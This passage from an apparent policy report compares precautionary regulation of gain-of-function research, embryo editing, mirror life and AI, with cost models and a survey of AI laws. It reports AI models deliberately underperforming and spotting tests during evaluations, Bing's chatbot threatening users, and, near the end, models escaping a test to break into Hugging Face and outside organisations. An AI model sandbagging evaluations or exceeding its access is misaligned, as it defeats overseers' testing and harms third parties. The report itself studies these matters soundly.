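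- **May 2024.** The White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later.
- **May 2025.** The day before that policy was due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to replace the policy within 120 days.
- **July 2026.** The replacement appeared, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, including making an organism spread more easily or resist treatment. If a project only might have such an outcome, a new independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S.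 Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

Microbiologists objected that the categories are too broad. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thought the policy might prove too loose or too strict, because so much depends on how officials interpret it. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports his comments in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), along with the fact that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold. About half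 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The suspended tuberculosis projects suggest that the pause halted much research unrelated to the original worry about pandemic viruses. The policy also leaves a gap because it does not ban privately funded research, although institutions that take federal money must report such work if it falls within the definitions. A government working group is to consider further laws.

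Whether these responses came early or late depends partly on where Covid-19 came from, which is still unsettled. If the virus came from a laboratory doing this kind of research, the first serious harm dates from 2019, and the controls in force at the time failed. If it came from animals, the research has not yet caused a serious harm from which to measure the timing.

The virus rules have also changed less predictably than the recombinant DNA rules did in the 1970s. The NIH relaxed the recombinant DNA rules step by step, mostly through a public committee. The virus rules tightened after laboratory accidents, loosened three years later, and changed again with a new president. A scientist planning a five-year project in 2023 could not have known which rules would apply when it ended.

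The NIH may now replace the old recombinant DNA rules as well. In August 2026 it published a draft policy that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research (NIH, 2026). The 1976 guidelines applied to organisms because of how they were made, whereas the draft would give more weight to the danger they pose.

### The edited babies

CRISPR, which biologists adapted for editing genes in 2012, lets them cut DNA at a chosen place cheaply and fairly accurately. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. The organisers of Asilomar had left the genetic engineering of people off their agenda, but forty years later some of the same scientists took up the subject. Paul Berg and David Baltimore helped write an article in *Science* in March 2015 that discouraged any attempt to make edited children, and Baltimore chaired an international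 summit on human gene editing in Washington that December.

The summit's organisers said that it would be "irresponsible" to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos.

Several countries had banned the practice long before. Germany did so in 1990, and a European convention of 1997 prohibits deliberate changes to the genes of a person's descendants. Chinese government guidelines of 2003 also banned it, but carried no criminal penalty. Counting from the German law would make the capability interval −28 years and the response by far the earliest of the five.

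In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. If exposing children to an unnecessary medical risk counts as serious harm, the capability and the harm arrived together, about three years after the summit. The scientific community had acted early by either measure, but this did not protect the three children.

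The case also casts some doubt on the idea that scientists in 1974 had nothing to gain from breaking the moratorium. He Jiankui intended to publish and seems to have expected admiration. A few foreign scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy, and none made this public. The lack of any known breach in 1974 and 1975 is therefore slightly weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, although biologists then had much less reason to keep quiet about one another.

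In March 2019 Berg and seventeen other scientists and ethicists called for a fixed-term global moratorium on heritable editing, after which each country could decide its own policy. Governments did not adopt one. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison that December, and an amendment that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime in China to implant an edited embryo. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". By late 2025 start-ups in the United States were raising money to study it.

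The births led to a stricter law, at least in China. As in the ozone case, a mild early measure was followed by a firm one after visible damage. Recombinant DNA had no such event to prompt a law.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of these opposite forms.

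Immune systems, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, evolved to recognise ordinary molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that such an organism could cause life-threatening infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Most antibiotics would not work against it.

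In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries set out these risks in *Science*. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several scientists who had tried to make mirror bacteria now agree that nobody should. WHO estimates that the ability to make them is at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

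As with Szilard, the count could start earlier. According to WHO, scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades, but nobody had assessed them thoroughly. Some early writing was enthusiastic. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that George Church and Ed Regis, in *Regenesis*, presented mirror life as naturally contained because it would hardly interact with other living things. That isolation now looks like the main hazard, since an organism that nothing can eat or infect may spread unchecked. Church was one of the 38 scientists who signed the warning.

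At Asilomar in 1975, Sydney Brenner's proposal to use weakened bacteria allowed recombinant DNA research to continue. "Confronting risks of mirror life" (2024) rejects a similar approach. It recommends that nobody build mirror organisms, even with engineered safeguards, because a single failure might be impossible to reverse.

The response to mirror life has been quick but mostly consists of advice. Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025, and Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Participants in the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar supported a statement against creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter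 on catastrophic biological risks, reports that an American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly stated that mirror organisms should never be created.

Governments can withhold research funding more easily than they can pass laws. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder has done no more than add mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, told the magazine he was disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 went further by including the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban, though in a footnote. Huxiu reports that no government had passed a law against the research as of September 2026.

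*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that scientists should not take the final step of making a complete mirror organism. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to stop, because mirror molecules could make useful, long-lasting medicines. United Nations University reports that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. Some scientists would also rule out making a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins. The American ban names only the finished organism, so it is doubtful whether it would cover a mirror ribosome.

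Others disagree about the form that rules should take. At a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, want people to consider the opportunities, such as more stable medicines and long-term data storage, as well as the risks. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by founding members of the American biosecurity advisory board, proposes a test that they first developed for dangerous virus research. Its first question is whether the work addresses a problem humanity needs to solve to protect itself from a serious threat. Work on mirror bacteria would have difficulty passing, because chemists can probably make the useful molecules without them.

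Nobody can test the warning by experiment without creating the organism. According to the notes of the British expert meeting, many of the risks will remain poorly understood "unless it comes into being". This is an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma, and Collingridge's preference for correctable mistakes clearly favours not building the organism.

Unlike Asilomar, the mirror life campaign offers some evidence on whether scientists can prepare for a distant hazard. They can organise a warning a decade or more ahead, persuade international bodies to take it up, and obtain a funding ban from one large government within two years. But so far they have given up very little, because nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium, no company depended on it, and its benefits were speculative. The restraint will face a real test if the last steps become cheap or a laboratory decides it needs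 mirror bacteria to make a valuable drug.

### How much can famous cases prove?

These cases were chosen largely because they are famous, as are the cases in much of the literature. Vermeer says he chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules for AI. Some writers choose cases with a conclusion in mind. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for a way to pause the training of frontier AI models and cites four past arrangements as precedents, but a writer who opposed a pause could choose four others.

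This kind of selection can badly distort estimates of how often warnings are right. Suppose experts issue 100 serious warnings about new technologies, and ten prove correct. If historians remember all ten but only five of the 90 false alarms, their readers will know of fifteen cases and conclude that two-thirds of such warnings are right, when the true figure is one in ten.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected cases in which authorities had ignored early evidence, such as asbestos and mad cow disease, so the responses were bound to look late. For a second volume in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for the opposite mistake. They examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged only four to be cases of needless regulation. This is useful evidence against the claim that regulators constantly overreact, but the count depends on which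 alarms people had complained about and how strictly they defined a false one.

The table at the start of this section includes only technologies that were eventually restricted, because the time from warning to first restriction can't be measured without a restriction. If experts warned about a technology in 1990 and nobody has restricted it since, the table leaves it out, even though its warning interval is already more than 36 years. The typical response is therefore probably slower than the table suggests. The table also leaves out technologies that did serious harm without any warning.

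The biological cases are also not independent of one another. Berg and Baltimore helped shape the response to embryo editing, the influenza researchers knew about the 1974 moratorium, and opponents of mirror life made their case at Asilomar. Biologists may keep responding to new hazards with a pause and a conference because they are following one tradition, so the four cases should not be counted as separate discoveries that the method works.

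The cases better support claims that something can happen, since one example is enough to show that. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can agree to cut a profitable product before the science is complete. He Jiankui's experiment shows that an early and widely supported restriction can fail because of one determined person. Hatz similarly argues that people can learn from nuclear history which approaches failed, or see that an ambitious proposal is conceivable, even if AI differs from the bomb in most respects. Neither use requires the cases to be typical, but estimating how often voluntary restraint fails would. That estimate would have to start from a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

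## When does it pay to act before the evidence is in?

A regulator who cannot tell from history how likely a warning is to be right must still choose between restricting a technology now and waiting to learn more. Simple arithmetic shows which facts that choice depends on.

### A model with two periods

Suppose nobody knows whether a hazard is real until the second of two periods, when everybody finds out. A regulator can restrict the work immediately or wait for the answer. The numbers in this example are invented, and the costs could be in millions of dollars.

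| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the hazard is real | 1% |
| D | Damage it would do if nobody restricted the work | 1,000 |
| f | Share of the damage that restricting now averts | 0.8 |
| g | Share that waiting for the answer averts | 0.3 |
| c₁ | Cost of the restriction in the first period | 1 |
| c₂ | Cost of the restriction in the second period | 10 |

Restricting a technology only after the evidence is in prevents less damage, because some of the harm has already happened or become impossible to stop. The restriction is also more burdensome by then because more people would be using the technology.

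The regulator compares expected costs, which it calculates by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the hazard proves real, restricting the work in the second period is worthwhile under any policy, because it costs 10 and averts at least 300.

- **Restrict now and lift the rules if the hazard proves unreal.** The regulator pays 1 at the start. There is a 1 per cent chance of a further 200 in damage and 10 in continued restriction. The expected cost is 1 + 0.01 × 210 = 3.1.
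- **Wait.** There is a 1 per cent chance of 700 in damage and 10 in restriction, so the expected cost is 0.01 × 710 = 7.1.
- **Restrict now with rules that nobody can lift.** The regulator pays 1 and then 10 whatever the truth is, and still has a 1 per cent chance of 200 in damage. The expected cost is 11 + 0.01 × 200 = 13.

In general, restricting now with rules that the regulator can lift is better than waiting when c₁ < p(f − g)D. The right-hand side is the expected damage that early action prevents, here 5. If nobody can lift the rules, the left-hand side becomes c₁ + (1 − p)c₂, or 10.9, because 99 times out of 100 an unneeded restriction continues to burden society.

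The best and worst of these policies begin with the same restriction and differ only in whether someone can remove it later. Making the restriction permanent is even worse than ignoring the hazard forever, which has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

If the regulator can lift the rules later, acting early is worthwhile when the hazard has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being real. If the rules are permanent, the chance has to be above about 2.2 per cent. Two people could therefore agree that the chance is 1 per cent and still disagree about whether to act early, because one of them doubts that the regulator will ever lift the rules.

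Most real rules fall between these extremes. In this example, early action is still better than waiting if the regulator has at least a 60 per cent chance of removing a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. The recombinant DNA rules were close to the favourable end, since the NIH exempted most of the work within about five years. A rule with no review date, or one that protects an established company from competitors, is more likely to outlast the reason for it.

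### Irreversible choices

Arrow and Fisher (1974) set out the general principle in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, published the same year as the Berg letter. They criticized studies of pollution for treating uncertain effects as certain. They then considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody could restore it afterwards and people would later learn more about its value. They showed that the chance to learn gives preservation an extra value, so a planner who ignores that chance undervalues preservation.

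Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about the average result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road would bring benefits worth 100, and that the forest will turn out to be worth either 20 or 160, with equal odds. A planner who goes by the forest's average value, 90, builds the road and expects to gain 10. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value builds only if it is 20, which gives an even chance of gaining 80, or 40 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 30 more than building now, and is the better choice unless the delay costs more than 30. Economists call this extra 30 the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines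 as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment.

The result requires that one choice be irreversible, that the other stay open, and that useful information arrive in time. The original proofs covered only simple cases, such as all-or-nothing projects. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

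Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) connect this work to the precautionary principle. They argue that the existing theory of risk management gave poor guidance on hazards where information about the damage keeps arriving.

Irreversibility favours restriction only if people can undo the restriction. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when a business buys equipment that has only one use. After a temporary halt to cloning virus DNA, the work can still be either resumed or banned. But a law that bankrupts an industry or scatters a research field removes the option to resume, and then the argument from 1974 counts against acting early.

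### Adopting a technology gradually

The two-period model has one decision and one moment of discovery. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a continuing series of decisions, with AI in mind. Their imaginary economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that makes output grow faster. The new technology may also turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. They assume that:

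- if a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of striking each year, so every quiet year makes people more confident that none is coming
- the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities
- some sectors cannot switch back after a disaster
- society learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology
- the planner is neutral about risk and discounts the future at a rate above the technology's growth rate

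A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. In the paper's main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, it would arrive after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. At the start, a sector that adopts has about a 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 per cent chance per year of getting stuck. If no disaster occurs, the planner's estimate of the chance that one is coming falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40.

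Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors with the least potential for damage and speed up later. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2 per cent to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. It does more damage if it goes wrong, and when growth is high compared with the discount rate, a short delay reduces the total future benefit only slightly. This result applies only where the damage in a sector would be at least as large as the new technology's output there. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Gans (2024) describes their finding as a precautionary motive for delay.

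Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use in each sector according to the harm that companies ignore. If such a tax is impractical, the government could let companies in low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and make those in the most dangerous sectors wait until a fixed date.

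The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. AI experts in a survey put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 10 per cent, and Acemoglu and Lensman doubled that to 20 per cent to include lesser harms. They warn that the values that determine the best path are hugely uncertain.

People have taken up AI much faster than this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce for governments, puts the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, about three years after ChatGPT's launch. Adoption at that pace is hard to call gradual, although using a chatbot is not the same as rebuilding a sector of the economy around it.

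The model also takes the technology's rate of improvement as given, so it can inform decisions about where and when to use AI but is of little use in deciding whether developers should stop building more capable models.

### Where the models can mislead

Both models require a probability, and there may be no sound way to estimate one for a new hazard. In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise this objection to estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). They write that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" and conclude that estimating the probability is not meaningful.

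The two-period model can reduce this problem, because the regulator only has to judge whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. A regulator who cannot say whether the probability is 1 per cent or 10 per cent can still be confident that it is above 0.2 per cent. Paul Berg's group had no estimate in 1974 either, but it asked colleagues to pause only a few kinds of experiment.

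However, this only helps if people roughly agree about the damage. If D were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would fall to 0.02 per cent, and anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can justify restricting almost anything. Cass Sunstein's objection to strong precaution also applies, because a restriction may itself carry a small risk of disaster, for example by delaying a vaccine before a pandemic. For threats to human survival, the answer also depends on how much people dislike risk. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that this matters a great deal when weighing faster growth against a small chance of extinction.

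The assumption about learning is at least as important. In the two-period model, the truth becomes known at a set time, whether or not the regulator has restricted the work. This was roughly true of recombinant DNA, because scientists could test weakened bacteria on mice inside a sealed laboratory while the rules were in force. With AI, some faults appear only when people use the product. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

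If a restriction prevents people from learning whether the hazard is real, they may never have grounds to lift it. A rule written as temporary then has the expected loss of a permanent one, 13 instead of 3.1. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could speed up learning, and suggest that this might justify trying a technology in a few sectors first. That is sensible where a failed trial would do limited harm, but not for mirror bacteria, where the first failure might be disastrous.

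Delay can also do permanent harm. A patient who dies while waiting for a treatment gains nothing when the regulator approves it a year later. The model can include such losses in the first-period cost, c₁, but people may underestimate them because nobody knows who the patients would have been. If the true c₁ were 6 instead of 1, restricting early would lead to a loss of 8.1, compared with 7.1 for waiting, so waiting would become the better choice. Acemoglu and Lensman's claim that short delays do little harm is reasonable for economic output, which mostly arrives later instead of disappearing, but it is much less convincing when lives are at stake.

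### How much evidence should AI policy need?

Bengio and colleagues call the choice facing governments the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. In the two-period model, the first danger is incurring c₂ without benefit, and the second is the difference between f and g.

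In July 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI similarly warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the two statements are not really independent.

Evidence is slow to arrive partly because researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Companies also know what went wrong during development and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Waiting will not fix this second problem unless somebody makes them disclose more.

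Several people have responded to the uncertainty by asking for a high standard of proof. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues published in 2024, argued that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if governments pursue "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to keep existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

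Bommasani's group, by then twenty people, published an article in *Science* in 2025 arguing for evidence-based AI policy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which cites that article, proposes that NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, take on building agreement among scientists.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, had already replied to the 2024 version. They do not object to evidence, but think that demanding too much of it before acting can make it harder to gather. They give several reasons to expect the existing evidence to be skewed:

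- Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened.
- Researchers study what is easy to measure. They can spot an openly racist answer more easily than a subtle bias in the words a model associates with different groups.
- A good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.
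- Industry pays for much of the research. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen authors of the 2024 article had company ties that it did not disclose.

The tobacco and fossil fuel industries asked for more research as a way of delaying regulation. That is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the existing evidence is sufficient. People with no financial stake might make the same request, and sometimes they would be right.

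Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing information.

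They list fifteen process measures, including registering the most capable models with the government, reporting incidents, letting independent experts assess risks, and protecting whistleblowers. Several require companies to keep records that a court could later examine. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the document in a lawsuit. A legal duty to keep records would prevent companies from following that advice.

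The two-period model helps show why such measures are attractive. Suppose a reporting rule costs 0.2 in each period and warns the government earlier, so that waiting averts half the damage instead of 30 per cent. The expected cost of waiting falls from 7.1 to 5.1, or 5.5 including the reports, so the rule is worth having even if nobody repeals it. Waiting with the rule is still worse than an early restriction that the regulator can lift, which costs 3.1, so the government still has to decide whether to restrict the work as well.

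Opponents worry that reporting duties will burden developers and lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this reporting, and that if legislators go further because of the reports, the evidence will have served its purpose. The second reply is strong, but the first is weaker for small companies, and the claim that the extra paperwork would do negligible harm is an unmeasured judgement.

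The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and for governments to look into transparency requirements, though it did not say exactly what regulators should do. Casper's group would hold back some substantive rules. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations. The remaining dispute is mostly about which policies count as highly committal, and the model supports judging that by how hard a policy would be to undo.

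### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified safety measure if a specified capability appears. Its supporters hope that people who disagree about how likely a hazard is can still agree on what to do if certain signs of it appear. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example involving chemical and biological weapons in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

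The "if" is a tripwire capability. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. An AI model would cross the tripwire if its advice gave that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

The "then" requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it. This promise gives real protection if such a model arrives next year. Someone who thinks the model is decades away can also accept the promise, because until then it requires little more than running the tests.

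DuPont's vague promise about CFCs shows why the condition that triggers action has to be precise. A numerical threshold is harder to reinterpret, provided that someone can measure whether a model has crossed it.

It is difficult to measure how much AI models help novices build biological or chemical weapons. The ideal experiment would give models to some novices and not to others, and count how many in each group managed to build a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can substitute a harmless microbe that poses similar technical problems, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 only checked whether a model could answer questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly is probably not dangerous, but a good score is much weaker evidence of danger, because passing an exam is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work.

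A test can also miss an ability that the model has. Different instructions, further training or extra software tools may bring out skills the testers never saw. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their true ability when tested. A developer could therefore keep its promise and still release a model that had crossed the tripwire.

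The two-period model gives a rough estimate of how reliable the tests need to be. Suppose that testing is free and never raises a false alarm, and that the developer applies the restriction only when a test detects the hazard. If the test always detects the hazard in time, the expected cost is 2.1, which is lower than the cost of restricting everyone from the start. If it does so only half the time, the expected cost is 4.6. An early restriction that the regulator can lift has an expected cost of 3.1, so the test has to catch the hazard in time about four times out of five to do better.

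Developers can compensate by acting when a model seems to be getting close to the tripwire. This leads to more false alarms, but these do little harm if the developer can remove the safeguards once better tests show they are unnecessary. Several companies did something similar in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Only a year earlier, Karnofsky had written that even the best models did not seem close to his tripwire.

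That is a short time to build mature tests and safeguards, and Karnofsky had warned against counting on having them in time. He described the work as "experimenting and prototyping", and said the commitments might not be ready to contain dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years. He also thought voluntary promises would not be enough in the long run, and that governments would need to enforce them.

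Until then, he suggested, a company could include an escape clause allowing it to abandon its promise if a competitor that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. This protects the careful company from falling behind, but it also means the promise may lapse when the race is closest.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong forum post, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share their developers' goals. The post argues that models have now met, or nearly met, all its conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. It is easy to choose conditions in hindsight that models have already met, and "what looks like" deception is a very loose standard. But the underlying worry is reasonable, because people get used to each new capability as it arrives, and a company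 that sets its own conditions for pausing can change them.

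## When did governments act on AI?

The first binding rules on AI took effect before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2022 China began regulating the algorithms that choose what people see online, and that October the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Most of the rules for developers of frontier AI came after that release, and some have no legal force or have yet to take effect.

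| Measure | Agreed or announced | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | Companies using them in online services in mainland China | In force since March 2022 |
| US chip export controls | October 2022 | Exporters of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | In force after several revisions |
| Chinese measures on generative AI | July 2023 | Companies offering it to the public in mainland China | In force since August 2023 |
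| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Mainly federal agencies, with some reporting duties for developers | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Partly in force; last duties due in August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Developers of the most powerful models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Developers of the most powerful models | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
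| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Nobody, as a matter of law | Signed by six companies |
| Manchester Compact | November 2026 | Nobody | A British proposal |

### A European law drafted before ChatGPT

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most other systems faced light rules or none.

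This works well for a product with one known purpose. But a company that builds a large language model can't know whether its customers will use it to mark exams, write advertisements or screen job applicants. The 2021 draft did not clearly give such a company any duties.

EU governments had noticed before ChatGPT that the draft law lacked rules on general-purpose AI, and their joint position of December 2022 included some. ChatGPT turned this technical question into the main dispute. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models. That November France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the final law included a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts.

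The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, report serious incidents and reduce certain risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists these risks as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to define, but it will miss dangerous models if developers learn to get the same abilities with less computing. The European Commission can change the threshold and add individual models to the group.

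The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates:

- **2 February 2025.** Bans on eight practices took effect, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **2 August 2025.** The duties for general-purpose models began, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. Chatbots also had to tell users that they were talking to a machine.
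- **2 December 2026.** A ninth ban took effect, which the European Commission's *AI Act* describes as covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.
- **2 December 2027.** The rules for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, will apply.
- **2 August 2028.** The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply.

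### Why Europe postponed part of the law

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products. They depend on technical standards that describe how companies can comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the bodies published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

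In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules as part of a wider set of changes to EU digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the AI part from the rest so that they could pass it before the original deadline. The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. Passing the delay took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act itself.

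ChatGPT made the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act out of date, and lawmakers responded by adding duties for general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. The rules for hiring and credit, which were in the first draft, are now late and will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. One reason for the difference is that developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. They did not have to wait for formal standards, which the Commission has yet to request for their models.

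The postponement spares companies from following rules before anyone has settled what those rules mean in practice. It also leaves job applicants and borrowers without the law's protection for another sixteen months. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the original rules demand too much and that the EU has only gained time. That criticism seems fair, because a later deadline helps only if the standards are ready by then, and most are still unfinished.

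### The first test of Europe's powers

The European Commission can now demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, and that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request for information.

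A case for using them arose before they took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had also gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

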